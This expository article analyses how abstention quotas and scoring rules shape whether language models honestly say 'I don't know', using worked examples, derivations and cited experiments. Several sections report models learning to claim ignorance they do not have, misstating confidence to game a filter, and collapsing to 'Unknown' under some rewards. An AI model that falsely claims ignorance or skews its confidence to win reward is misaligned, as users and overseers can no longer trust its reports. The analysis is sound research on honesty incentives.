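# Whether quotas on saying "I don't know" distort honest uncertainty reporting in language models

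## What a quota on admitting ignorance is, and what honesty would require

Language models produce fluent answers even when they lack the facts, and researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, for example by replying "I don't know". Developers train models to abstain but also want to limit how often they do, since a model that keeps declining is of little use. A quota is any limit or target for how often a model abstains. How a quota affects honesty is an open question. A model limited to ten abstentions per hundred questions might abstain on the ten it is least likely to answer correctly, or it might abstain on easier questions and make up answers to the hardest ones.

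There is little direct evidence on such quotas, and no published experiment appears to give a model a fixed number of abstentions for a list of questions and then check whether it saves them up. The related work consists of theory, research on people who work under fixed limits, and experiments on models in similar situations. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) surveys abstention from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values, because a model may also decline when a question has no answer or when answering would do harm. Quotas on admitting ignorance concern only the model's own lack of knowledge.

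### One half-known question

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, illustrates its grading with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. Suppose a model favours 24.8 with 60% confidence, meaning it assigns a 60% probability to that answer being correct. It can give the number or abstain.

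Which is better depends on what a mistake costs. Let a correct answer score +1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. At confidence p, answering has an expected score of

$$p - L(1-p),$$

and this beats the zero for abstaining exactly when p is greater than L/(1+L). That fraction is the answering threshold, the confidence below which a model should abstain. At L = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the model with 60% confidence should answer, for an expected gain of 0.2. At L = 3 it is 75%, and answering would lose 0.6 on average. At L = 9 it is 90%.

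The same incentive can take other forms. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error penalty of L is strategically equivalent to scoring L/(1+L) for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. Deducting three points for an error therefore calls for the same behaviour as giving 75% credit for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts the threshold τ directly into the score, with 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for an error and 0 for abstaining. It also cautions that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success, which applies to every version.

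In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the best trade-off between making errors and abstaining in pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

When L is zero, the threshold is also zero, so any answer with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". This is ordinary accuracy grading, which gives 1 for a correct reply and 0 for everything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under this scheme, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, and argue that such grading helps hallucinations persist. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday: a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right,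 while abstaining always scores zero. Most influential tests are graded this way. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

Penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

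Kalai and colleagues also tested, in their own run, how GPT-5-mini's responses to SimpleQA questions changed when the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit. Abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and errors from 20.8% to 76.7%. On net, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. The prompt was an instruction to guess and not a quota, but the result gives some idea of how accurate a model's answers would be where a tight quota kept it from abstaining.

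### Confidence, calibration and honest scores

The threshold works well only if the model's confidence is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days for which she gives a 60% chance of rain, and the same definition applies to a model's confidence in its answers. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 90%, a threshold of 75% lets through answers that lose points on average.

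Calibration differs from reliability, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers everything wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right but always reports 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet has the worst possible calibration error.

Getting a forecaster to state her real confidence is a separate problem, and some natural-looking scoring rules fail at it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a forecaster who believes the chance of sun is 70%, cloud 20% and rain 10%. Her score is the probability she gave to the weather that arrives. Her expected score is 0.54 if she reports her real beliefs and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun, so she does better by exaggerating.

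A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. It is a rule for scoring stated probabilities under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces such rules to meteorology and notes their use in economics to elicit beliefs. The standard example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a true belief p and a stated probability q, the expected penalty works out as

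$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when q equals p. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) calculates an expected penalty of 0.24 for a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% and reports it honestly. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.33.

Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible when honest reporting is the reporter's best strategy. The three-outcome score meets this definition in a limited sense. The best policy is to abstain below the threshold and answer above it, which honestly reports only which side of the threshold one's confidence falls on. At L = 3, confidences of 76% and 99% lead to the same reply. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes such threshold scores as proper but not strictly proper, since they cannot distinguish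 two forecasts on the same side of the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, and that the three-outcome score is itself a threshold score, up to scaling and a term that depends only on correctness.

A fixed, known confidence threshold gives a workable standard of honesty. If the threshold is 75%, users can infer that the model's confidence was below 75% when it says "I don't know" and above 75% when it answers. Honesty requires both inferences to be true, so "I don't know" is a false claim if the model's confidence was above 75%.

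### Why developers want a limit

A model that always abstains makes no errors and gets zero under the three-outcome score. It would have come fourth when Jackson and colleagues scored 36 models with L = 1. No model came close to always abstaining, and the two lowest shares of questions attempted were 42% and 65%. The best models have since scored well above zero. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the standings for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test, with 54. But the same page also ranks models by hallucination rate, the share of errors among all replies that are not correct, and a model that never answered would get a perfect 0%.

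Abstaining too much is a real failure, not just a loophole in the scoring. *Abstention fine-tuning*, meaning further training on examples of when to decline, can leave a model too cautious or too ready to answer, according to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026). *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test in which models answer with the help of retrieved documents, shows the cautious case. Trust-Align 3B, a small model fine-tuned to abstain, declined 395 questions that had answers. Other models got 65.7% of those right, against 68.5% for answerable questions in general, so the declined questions were only slightly harder. On the questions it attempted, Trust-Align 3B was about as accurate as the model it was built from (52.2% against 50.3%), so declining so many questions did little for its accuracy. This may be partly because the test took the model outside the setting it was trained for, but such figures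 would still give a developer good reason to want fewer abstentions.

### Kinds of quota

A cap sets a maximum, such as ten abstentions per hundred questions. Researchers on selective classification usually express this limit as coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, so this cap means coverage of at least 90%. An exact quota requires exactly ten abstentions. A soft quota sets a target rate and penalises departures from it without forbidding them.

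A cap on abstentions matters only when the model would otherwise exceed it, and then it can only turn abstentions into answers. An exact quota can also turn answers into abstentions. If only four questions in an easy set of a hundred fall below the threshold, an exact quota of ten makes the model falsely say "I don't know" to six questions it knows well enough to answer.

The timing of the questions matters as much as the size of the quota. If a model sees all hundred questions at once, it can rank them and decline the ten it is least confident about. If they come one at a time and each reply is final, it has to decide whether to decline each question before seeing the later ones.

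Developers can also impose the limit in different places. In training, they can penalize the model for abstaining too often. In the prompt, they can allow it five abstentions for the list that follows. They can also use a separate program that takes the model's answers with some measure of uncertainty and withholds the most doubtful. Franc and colleagues design selection rules of this last type, which need only a score that correctly ranks cases by risk, not knowledge of how the classifier works. Because the program decides when to abstain, the model's honesty matters only if the program relies on the model's own statements of confidence.

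### Four ways a quota can distort the reports

An invented example shows how the distortions differ. Five questions arrive one after another, and each error subtracts three points, so the threshold without a quota is 75%. The table compares four policies, three of which are capped at two abstentions.

| Confidence, in order of arrival | No quota | Cap of two, whole list visible | Cap of two, no saving | Cap of two, saving from the start |
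|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | abstain | abstain | abstain | answer |
| 70% | abstain | answer | abstain | answer |
| 20% | abstain | abstain | answer | abstain |
| 55% | abstain | answer | answer | abstain |
| 95% | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| Expected total score | +0.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.8 |

When the model can see the whole list, the cap's only effect is a *shifted threshold*. The model abstains on the two questions it knows least about, and the threshold for answering drops from 75% to somewhere between 40% and 55%. Every quota that binds has at least this effect. A penalty of between 0.8 and 1.4 points per abstention would produce the same behaviour here. The reports are still orderly, so a user who knew the new threshold could read them correctly, but a user who still assumed 75% would trust the 55% answer too much.

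*Hoarding* means answering a question the model would otherwise decline, to save an abstention for later. The last column shows two cases. Saving an abstention on the 70% question is sensible because worse questions follow, but saving one on the 40% question turns out badly because only one later question is worse. Hoarding is therefore not always a mistake for the model, though the user gets an answer that the model would have withheld with unlimited abstentions.

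*Misplacement* is abstaining on a question the model knows better while answering one it knows less well. The policy without any saving does this most severely, declining a question at 70% confidence and then answering one at 20%. Misplacement is the more serious fault because abstentions no longer mark the more doubtful questions, so no threshold can explain the replies. It is also inefficient. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that the best classifier abstains where its confidence is lowest, whether each abstention carries a fixed penalty or only the abstention rate is limited.

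The remaining distortion is in how the answer is worded. When a quota turns an abstention into an answer, the model can still be honest by writing that 24.8 is a guess with about a three-in-five chance of being right. The answer shows *false confidence* if it gives the number without indicating any uncertainty.

Whether a quota on "I don't know" encourages a model to leave out its doubts depends on which replies count against the quota, and graders differ on this. The grading prompt in *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test on videos of physical events, counts a hedged reply as an answer if it commits to something, while the one in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists expressions of high uncertainty among the signs of abstention. A model can voice all its doubts and still meet a quota under the first convention, but under the second it has to leave doubts out to stay within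 the limit. The choice of convention can also change measurements considerably. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* scored OLMo 3 Final in two ways that differed by 0.309 at a threshold of 75%, and 0.273 of the gap came from how each score identified an abstention.

### Reasoning about a quota and being shaped by one

Words such as "saving" and "spending" suggest that a model keeps count and plans ahead. Some models can do that. If the prompt contains a list of questions and limits how many the model can decline to answer, a model that writes out its reasoning may discuss which ones to abstain on. But rewards in training can produce some of the same distortions without any such reasoning.

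Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, explain how rewarding "I don't know" affects a model in reinforcement learning, where training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. Their algorithm draws eight replies to the same question, compares each reply's reward with the group's average, and reinforces those above it. Suppose that "I don't know" always earns a reward of b, and that an answer earns r only if it is correct, which happens with probability p. When a group contains both kinds of reply, training favours abstaining, on average, if b is greater than pr. One of the models they trained was right about 70% of the time when it answered grade-school maths problems. With r = 1, a reward of 0.8 for "I don't know" would push that model towards abstaining, and a reward of 0.6 would push it towards answering. Comparing b with pr is a version of Chow's rule, but the model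 does not have to make the comparison itself. If the reward for abstaining is too high, training can produce a model that always abstains.

In this setting, a model can earn reward by saying "I don't know" when it does know. A checker can compare an answer with the reference, but it can't test whether the model really did not know, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Bottman and Oblomkov also found, in a logical deduction task, that a simple readout of a model's internal states still recovered the truth after training had eliminated the honest replies. A model's reports can therefore differ from what it represents internally, even without a plan to deceive.

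The two routes should produce different behavior. A model that answers each question in a separate conversation has no record of its earlier abstentions, so it cannot hoard them, though training may still have shifted its threshold or led it to abstain on the wrong questions. A model can hoard only if its context shows how much of the allowance is left. Hoarding need not involve deliberate planning, because training on whole lists of questions could reward it directly. To tell whether a model responds to the quota itself, an experimenter would have to change the remaining allowance, keep the question the same, and see whether the reply changes.

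## A quota applied to a whole batch of answers

When every question is available before any answer becomes final, a model cannot hoard its "I don't know" answers for later questions. This makes a quota on a whole batch the simplest kind to analyse, and C. K. Chow worked out the best way to use one in 1957.

### The best use of a batch quota

Suppose a model has a confidence for every question in a batch and can abstain on at most 20% of them. Under the three-outcome score, where an error loses L points, an answer at confidence p scores (1+L)p − L on average. If the model declines a question at 60% confidence and answers another at 30%, swapping the two replies uses no extra abstentions and raises the expected score by 0.3(1+L). Such a swap helps whenever a declined question has a higher confidence than an answered one, so the best policy is to decline questions in order of confidence, starting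 with the lowest. With a cap, the model stops abstaining when it runs out of abstentions or reaches the ordinary threshold of L/(1+L), whichever comes first. With an exact quota, it continues past the threshold if necessary until it has used every abstention.

Questions that tie at the confidence cutoff may require a random choice. Suppose 15% of the questions fall below 30% confidence and another 10% are at exactly 30%. Under a 20% cap, the model can say "I don't know" to only half of the tied questions, and it can pick that half at random. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* proves, for classification into two classes, that the rule is optimal for any mixture of cases once it includes this random choice. Chow's proof implicitly assumed there were no ties.

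Franc and colleagues prove a broader equivalence. A designer might penalise each abstention, guarantee a certain coverage and minimise the error rate, or guarantee a certain error rate and maximise coverage. All three approaches lead to the same strategy, differing only in the cutoff: take the best available answer to each question, rank the answers by risk, and abstain on those above the cutoff.

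### The price that a quota implies

It follows that a charge on abstentions can produce the same replies as a quota. If each abstention costs λ points, the model should answer when (1+L)p − L is greater than −λ, or equivalently when

$$p > \frac{L-\lambda}{1+L}.$$

To reproduce a quota whose cut falls at confidence t, a developer would set

$$\lambda = L-(1+L)t.$$

The implied value of one more abstention equals the expected loss from answering a question right at the cutoff between answering and abstaining, because the extra abstention would let the model avoid that loss.

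Take L = 1 and a large batch in which the model's confidences run evenly from 0 to 100%, and assume that they are calibrated. If the model answers everything above a threshold t, its average score per question is

$$\int_t^1 (2p-1)\,dp = t(1-t).$$

| | No quota | Cap of 20% | Exact quota of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering threshold | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 75% | 60% | 85% |
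| Share of declined questions the model would have got right | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| Score per question | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Implied price per abstention | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

In every hundred questions, the cap makes the model answer 30 that it would otherwise decline, all with confidence between 20% and 50%. On average it gets 10.5 of them right and 19.5 wrong, which lowers its score by nine points.

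The exact quota makes the model decline 20 questions on which its confidence is between 50% and 70%. It would have got 12 right and 8 wrong. To get the same behaviour without a quota, a developer would have to reward each abstention with 0.4 points instead of penalising it. "I don't know" is misleading for these 20 questions, since the model has an answer to each that is probably right.

The form of the score used in *Answer or Abstain* (2026) helps show the size of the shift, because a threshold of t corresponds to an error penalty of t/(1−t). The actual penalty is one point throughout this example, but the model behaves as if it were a quarter of a point under the 20% cap and two and a third points under the 70% quota.

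### The same confidence in a different batch

A penalty of 0.6 for abstaining and a 20% cap on abstentions lead to the same decisions only for a batch like the one above. With a fixed penalty, a developer knows the confidence threshold in advance but not how often the model will abstain. A quota fixes the abstention rate, so the threshold depends on the questions. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* identifies this as the key difference between the two settings, because a learner with a rate limit has to estimate the threshold from data. The estimate requires only a sample of typical questions and the model's confidence in its answer to each, not the correct answers. If the true abstention rate at a given threshold is 20%, an estimate from 1,000 questions would typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points.

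A model that has the whole batch doesn't need to estimate the distribution, because it can rank the questions by confidence and count off the quota. A developer needs the distribution to replace the quota with a penalty for each "I don't know". A model that must answer each question before it receives the later ones also needs it, and will lose points even with a perfect estimate.

If the next batch is easier, with confidences spread evenly from 25% to 100%, the same 20% cap raises the threshold to 40% and lowers the implied penalty for saying "I don't know" to 0.2. The model would then answer a question at 30% confidence in the harder batch but say "I don't know" to the same question at the same confidence in the easier one.

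Within each batch the reports are still honest as a ranking, because every declined question is at least as doubtful as every answered one. This fails across batches, because the model answers some questions at 25% confidence in one batch and declines others at 39% in the other. That is misplacement, even though the model followed the best policy each time. If the batches are of equal size and one cap covers both, the threshold is about 31% and the average score rises from 0.240 to 0.251. Separate caps lower the score only slightly here, but a user can no longer infer confidence from "I don't know" without knowing which batch it came from. An operator could fix that by publishing the threshold with each batch.

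Small batches make the meaning of an abstention even less clear, even if all the questions come from the same source. In a batch of ten drawn at random from the evenly spread questions, with two abstentions allowed, the model declines a question at 30% confidence about one time in five. In a batch of a hundred with twenty abstentions allowed, it declines such a question about one time in a hundred.

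A fixed confidence threshold avoids the problems of a batch quota only if the confidence estimates stay accurate when the questions change. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes a basic filter that asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true, converted the response into a probability using 500 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and released the answer if the probability exceeded a set threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, a 65% threshold should keep the error rate among released answers below 35%. The error rate was 23.0% on new TriviaQA questions but 63.2% on NQ-Open, a dataset of questions that people typed into a search engine.

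A developer who chose a threshold to get a particular abstention rate could also have missed that rate by a wide margin. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 40.2% to 0.1%, or two out of 2,000.

A quota uses only the order of the confidences, so an error that inflates them all without reordering them doesn't change which answers are withheld. The order was fairly reliable in the same study. A second filter, trained to recognise correct answers, scored a correct answer above a wrong one 85% of the time on TriviaQA and 79% of the time on NQ-Open. However, a well-ranked batch can still contain many wrong answers. At the 65% threshold, this filter released 14.7% of its NQ-Open answers, and 45.7% of those were wrong by the study's strict answer matching. A 20% cap on abstentions would have forced it to release more than five times as many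 answers, with all the extra ones ranked lower.

### Cutting off a model's answers from outside

If ranking is all that a batch quota needs, a model may not need to learn to abstain. An operator could let it answer everything and then withhold the least confident answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with training a model to abstain, using three models of seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA).

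Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of training a model to abstain. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model to add whether it is sure of its answer. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining that lies between the rewards for correct and wrong answers, and UCPO is a variant that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. To make the comparison with a rival system fair, they counted how many questions each trained model answered and used that number as an exact quota for the rival system's answers across the batch. They filled the quota with the rival system's most confident answers, breaking ties at random.

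Ties matter for semantic entropy, one of the confidence measures. It samples extra answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of doubt. Zhang and colleagues drew ten extra answers per question. Ten answers allow only 42 combinations of group sizes, so thousands of questions have to share a few dozen scores.

With coverage fixed at c, an error rate can fall only if the model answers better or if the system picks better questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects exactly:

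$$\text{error rate} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. Answering ability, G_ans, is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, G_dis, also called rejection precision, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

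The figures reported for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA imply that the original model gets about 398 of every 1,000 questions wrong. TruthRL declined 273, so the outside cut-off had to decline 273 as well. Using semantic entropy, the cut-off removed 237 errors and left 161 among 727 answers, an error rate of 22.1%. TruthRL removed 235 errors by abstaining, but its training had also corrected a net 45 answers, which lowered its error rate to 16.2%.

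The confidence measure makes a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the same answers by the average log-probability of their words, only 44% of the declined answers were wrong, compared with the 40% expected from declining at random.

The pattern held on average across the nine pairings of model and dataset. Rejection precision was 84.6% for the cut-off with semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL, so learning to abstain had not made TruthRL better than the cut-off at selecting which questions to decline. Its advantage came from answering ability, which added 5.1 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the original models for accuracy alone, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and applied the cut-off afterwards. They call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select, or TAPS. The table gives average error rates at matched coverage. Both cut-off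 columns use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

| Method for comparison | Error rate after abstention training | Cut-off on the original model | Cut-off after accuracy training (TAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL (average of three versions) | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

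TAPS had an error rate 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO, and the cut-off beat both even without accuracy training. The 1.5-point advantage over TruthRL is less certain. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, but the average depends on Qwen3-8B, where its error rate was 5.05 points lower; on the other two models it was 0.3 points higher. These results suggest that an outside cut-off does about as well as the best abstention training tested, at least for small models and short factual questions.

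The outside cut-off is also much easier to combine with a quota. An operator can move it at will, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage. Adding a cut-off to a model that already abstains can only increase abstentions, because the model gave no answer to release for the questions it declined. The cut-off therefore can't enforce a cap on abstentions unless the model attempts every question.

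### Rewarding a model for its confidence score

In TAPS, the model always gives an answer rather than saying "I don't know", and a separate program uses a probe to decide whether to show it. Zhang and colleagues fitted the probe after the accuracy training had finished, so the model could not learn to pass it. Under those conditions, an outside cut-off removes the incentive to abstain on the wrong questions.

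The incentive returns if the model states its own confidence and training rewards it for the result after the cut-off is applied. In the evenly spread batch, with L = 1, a 20% cap and a separate reward for each reply, an answer at 30% confidence loses 0.4 points on average. The model does better if the filter withholds that answer, and it can get it withheld by stating a lower confidence for it than for the other questions. The same is true of every question below 50%. If the model learns to state zero for all of them, half the batch is tied at the bottom and the filter has to pick abstentions from that half at random. The average score then drops from 0.16 to 0.10, and the abstentions no longer mark the most doubtful questions.

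The exact 70% quota encourages overstated confidence. Stating 100% is advantageous on every question above 50%, so 50 questions in a hundred become candidates for 30 places, and the average score falls from 0.21 to 0.15.

Replacing the quota with the penalty or bonus it implies for each abstention removes both problems. With a penalty of 0.6 per abstention, abstaining raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is below 20%, and the number of abstentions that maximizes that score matches the cap. A bonus of 0.4 per abstention does the same for the 70% quota. Rewarding the total score for the batch would also make it optimal to rank the questions honestly by confidence, although the model could still exaggerate its confidences as long as it kept them in the same order.

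That argument is a derivation, and the closest experiments score stated confidence without any quota. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained small models to give an answer and a confidence c. One reward was 1 − 2(1−c)² for a correct answer and −2c² for a wrong one. A model that honestly reports a confidence of p scores p(2p−1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. At 30% the average is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, so the reward favors giving up on difficult questions.

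On a version of the reading test HotpotQA from which Tan and colleagues had removed some of the source passages, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct was less accurate when trained with rewards of this kind than when trained for correctness alone. Its accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones. Accuracy hardly changed on BigMath, a set of maths problems, but fell to almost zero on another maths set, DeepMath-103K. Some models trained with these rewards ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

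Tan and colleagues also prove that a suitable reward can make honest confidence the best policy. They start from the three-outcome score at a single threshold, then average it over many thresholds, counting the model as answering at every threshold below its stated confidence. If all thresholds have equal weight, the reward is c for a correct answer and c + ln(1−c) for a wrong one. The expected reward at a true confidence of p is then

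$$c+(1-p)\ln(1-c),$$

which is highest at c = p. The averaged reward has practical drawbacks, though. On DeepMath-103K it reduced accuracy on the easiest questions from 53.1% to 33.1%, although on the other datasets it cost at most about two and a half points.

Other training rewards push confidence up. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied rewards for certainty. One measure of certainty, how sharply the model's predictions concentrate on particular next words, rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2 during training, but problem-solving did not improve. Replies shrank from about 7,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to roughly 1,000 or fewer, because shorter replies scored as more certain. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewards based on a model's own confidence or self-agreement amplify the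 model's existing tendencies. Performance improves at first and then declines, and the method fails badly where the model is confident but wrong, which are the same errors that a confidence cut-off lets through.

These rewards ignore whether the answer is right, which makes them more extreme than a reward for correct answers that pass a filter. But ordinary accuracy training also damages confidence estimates somewhat. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training for correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. Zhang and colleagues found that such training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, most of all in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while a probe refitted to the trained model stayed comparatively stable.

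Using an estimator that the model can't alter offers partial protection. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct doubtful claims, using probes to supply the reward. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward by altering its own internal states. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. The rest depended on running the probes alongside it to flag claims for correction. The model could also still learn wording that the probes overrate, because they score the text it writes.

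## A quota spent one question at a time

A model that has to settle each reply before it sees the next question can't rank a batch and decline the questions it is least sure of. It has to weigh the current question against ones it hasn't seen. With a cap on abstentions, its best policy is therefore to save them in case harder questions come later.

### What an unused abstention is worth

Under the three-outcome score with L = 1, an answer at confidence p is worth 2p − 1 on average. Declining therefore gains 1 − 2p over answering, which is positive below the ordinary threshold of 50%. Under a quota, declining also uses up an abstention, so the gain has to exceed what that abstention would be worth later.

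We can calculate what an abstention is worth later by working backwards from the last question. Suppose again that the model's confidence is calibrated and evenly spread from 0 to 100%, and that one abstention is left. On the last question, the model has no reason to save the abstention, so it declines if its confidence is below 50%. This happens half the time and gains an average of half a point when it does, so an abstention saved for the last question is worth 0.25 points. On the question before, declining must therefore gain more than 0.25 points, so the model declines only if its confidence is below 37.5%.

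The same step works for any number of questions and abstentions. Let G_k(n) be the expected gain over answering everything when n questions remain and k abstentions are left. Then

$$G_k(n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{\,1-2p+G_{k-1}(n-1),\; G_k(n-1)\,\}\right],$$

where G is zero if no questions or no abstentions remain. The first option in the braces is to decline and the second is to answer. The model should decline when 1 − 2p is greater than G_k(n−1) − G_{k−1}(n−1), the value of carrying one more abstention forward.

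| Questions left, including this one | Value of keeping the last abstention | Threshold with one abstention left | Threshold with two left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.39 | 30.5% | 44.5% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 13.9% | 22.2% |

With one abstention left, if t is the threshold with n questions left, the threshold with n + 1 left is t − t²/2. The error penalty L changes only the starting point, L/(1+L), which is the threshold on the last question. That threshold is 75% at L = 3 and 50% at L = 1, but with ten questions left the thresholds are 14.8% and 13.9%. Early in a list with a tight cap, when the model admits ignorance therefore depends on how many chances to abstain remain and hardly at all on the error penalty.

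### The same words at different positions

A model allowed one abstention in ten questions says "I don't know" to the first question only if its confidence is below 13.9%. If it still has the abstention at the last question, it says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 50%. When it abstains, its confidence averages about 7% on the first question and 25% on the last. If it is 30% confident on a question, it answers if the question is among the first seven but abstains if the question is among the last three and the abstention is still unused.

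Every one of these abstentions is still true by the standard that applies without a quota, because a cap never raises the confidence threshold for answering above 50%. But the answers mislead users. On the first question the model answers at 14% confidence, and a user who assumes the usual 50% threshold would think the answer is more likely right than wrong.

Hoarding does make abstentions more informative, though. In 56% of ten-question lists, the best policy uses its one abstention on the question the model knows least about. In another 5% it never abstains, and in the remaining 39% it declines a question the model knows better than one it answers. A model that never saves its abstention, and declines the first question on which its confidence is below 50%, picks the least-known question in only 23% of lists. Training a model not to hoard abstentions can therefore make it misplace more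 of them.

### What it costs not to see ahead

The table compares policies for ten questions with L = 1 and evenly spread confidence. Gains are in points over answering everything.

| Policy | When the model abstains | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two abstentions, no saving | Below 50%, until both are gone | 0.99 |
| Two abstentions, one fixed threshold | Below about 27%, until both are gone | 1.28 |
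| Two abstentions, best hoarding | Below 15% to 50%, depending on what is left | 1.33 |
| Two abstentions, all questions visible first | On the two lowest, if below 50% | 1.46 |
| No quota | Below 50% | 2.50 |

Most of the loss comes from the cap itself. A model limited to two abstentions loses 1.04 points even if it can see every question in advance. It loses another 0.13 if it has to decide in order, and a further 0.34 if it doesn't save abstentions for later questions. A fixed threshold of about 27% recovers most of that 0.34 and gives every "I don't know" the same meaning.

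Mathematicians know this recursion from a hiring problem that Arthur Cayley first considered in 1875. An employer sees n candidates one at a time, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the highest total ability from k hires. Here the "ability" of a question is the gain from declining it, counted as zero when the model's confidence is above 50%. Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, confirm that the best choice depends only on the number of candidates and hires left, not on the abilities already collected. To ration its abstentions well, a model therefore needs the number of questions and abstentions left and an idea of how hard the questions usually are, but no record of which questions it declined.

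They also measure the loss from not seeing the candidates in advance. If ability can take only a fixed set of values, as when a model states its confidence in steps of ten percentage points, the total loss stays below a constant however long the list is. That constant can be large if some of the values are rare. Bray (2019) showed in *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* that the loss grows like the logarithm of the list's length when the values are evenly spread. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates* (2026) reports that it can grow faster, at least like the square of the logarithm, if the values fall into two separate clusters. A model that is either nearly sure or nearly clueless has confidences that fall roughly into two such clusters.

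All of these losses, measured per question, shrink towards zero as the list grows, so seeing the questions first matters mainly for short lists. Tracking how much of the budget is left matters more. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that policies fixed in advance, which can vary over time but ignore the remaining budget, generally lose an amount that grows like the square root of the list's length. Such policies tend to spend the budget too quickly and run out too soon. For ten questions, the fixed 27% threshold does nearly as well as the best policy, but it would fall further behind as the list grows.

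### Ends, unknown lengths and refills

A model that follows the best policy abstains more readily as it nears the end of the list. With two abstentions and two questions left, it has no reason to save any, so it declines any question on which its confidence is below 50%. A user who saw only the last few replies would think the model was much more cautious than it had been at the start.

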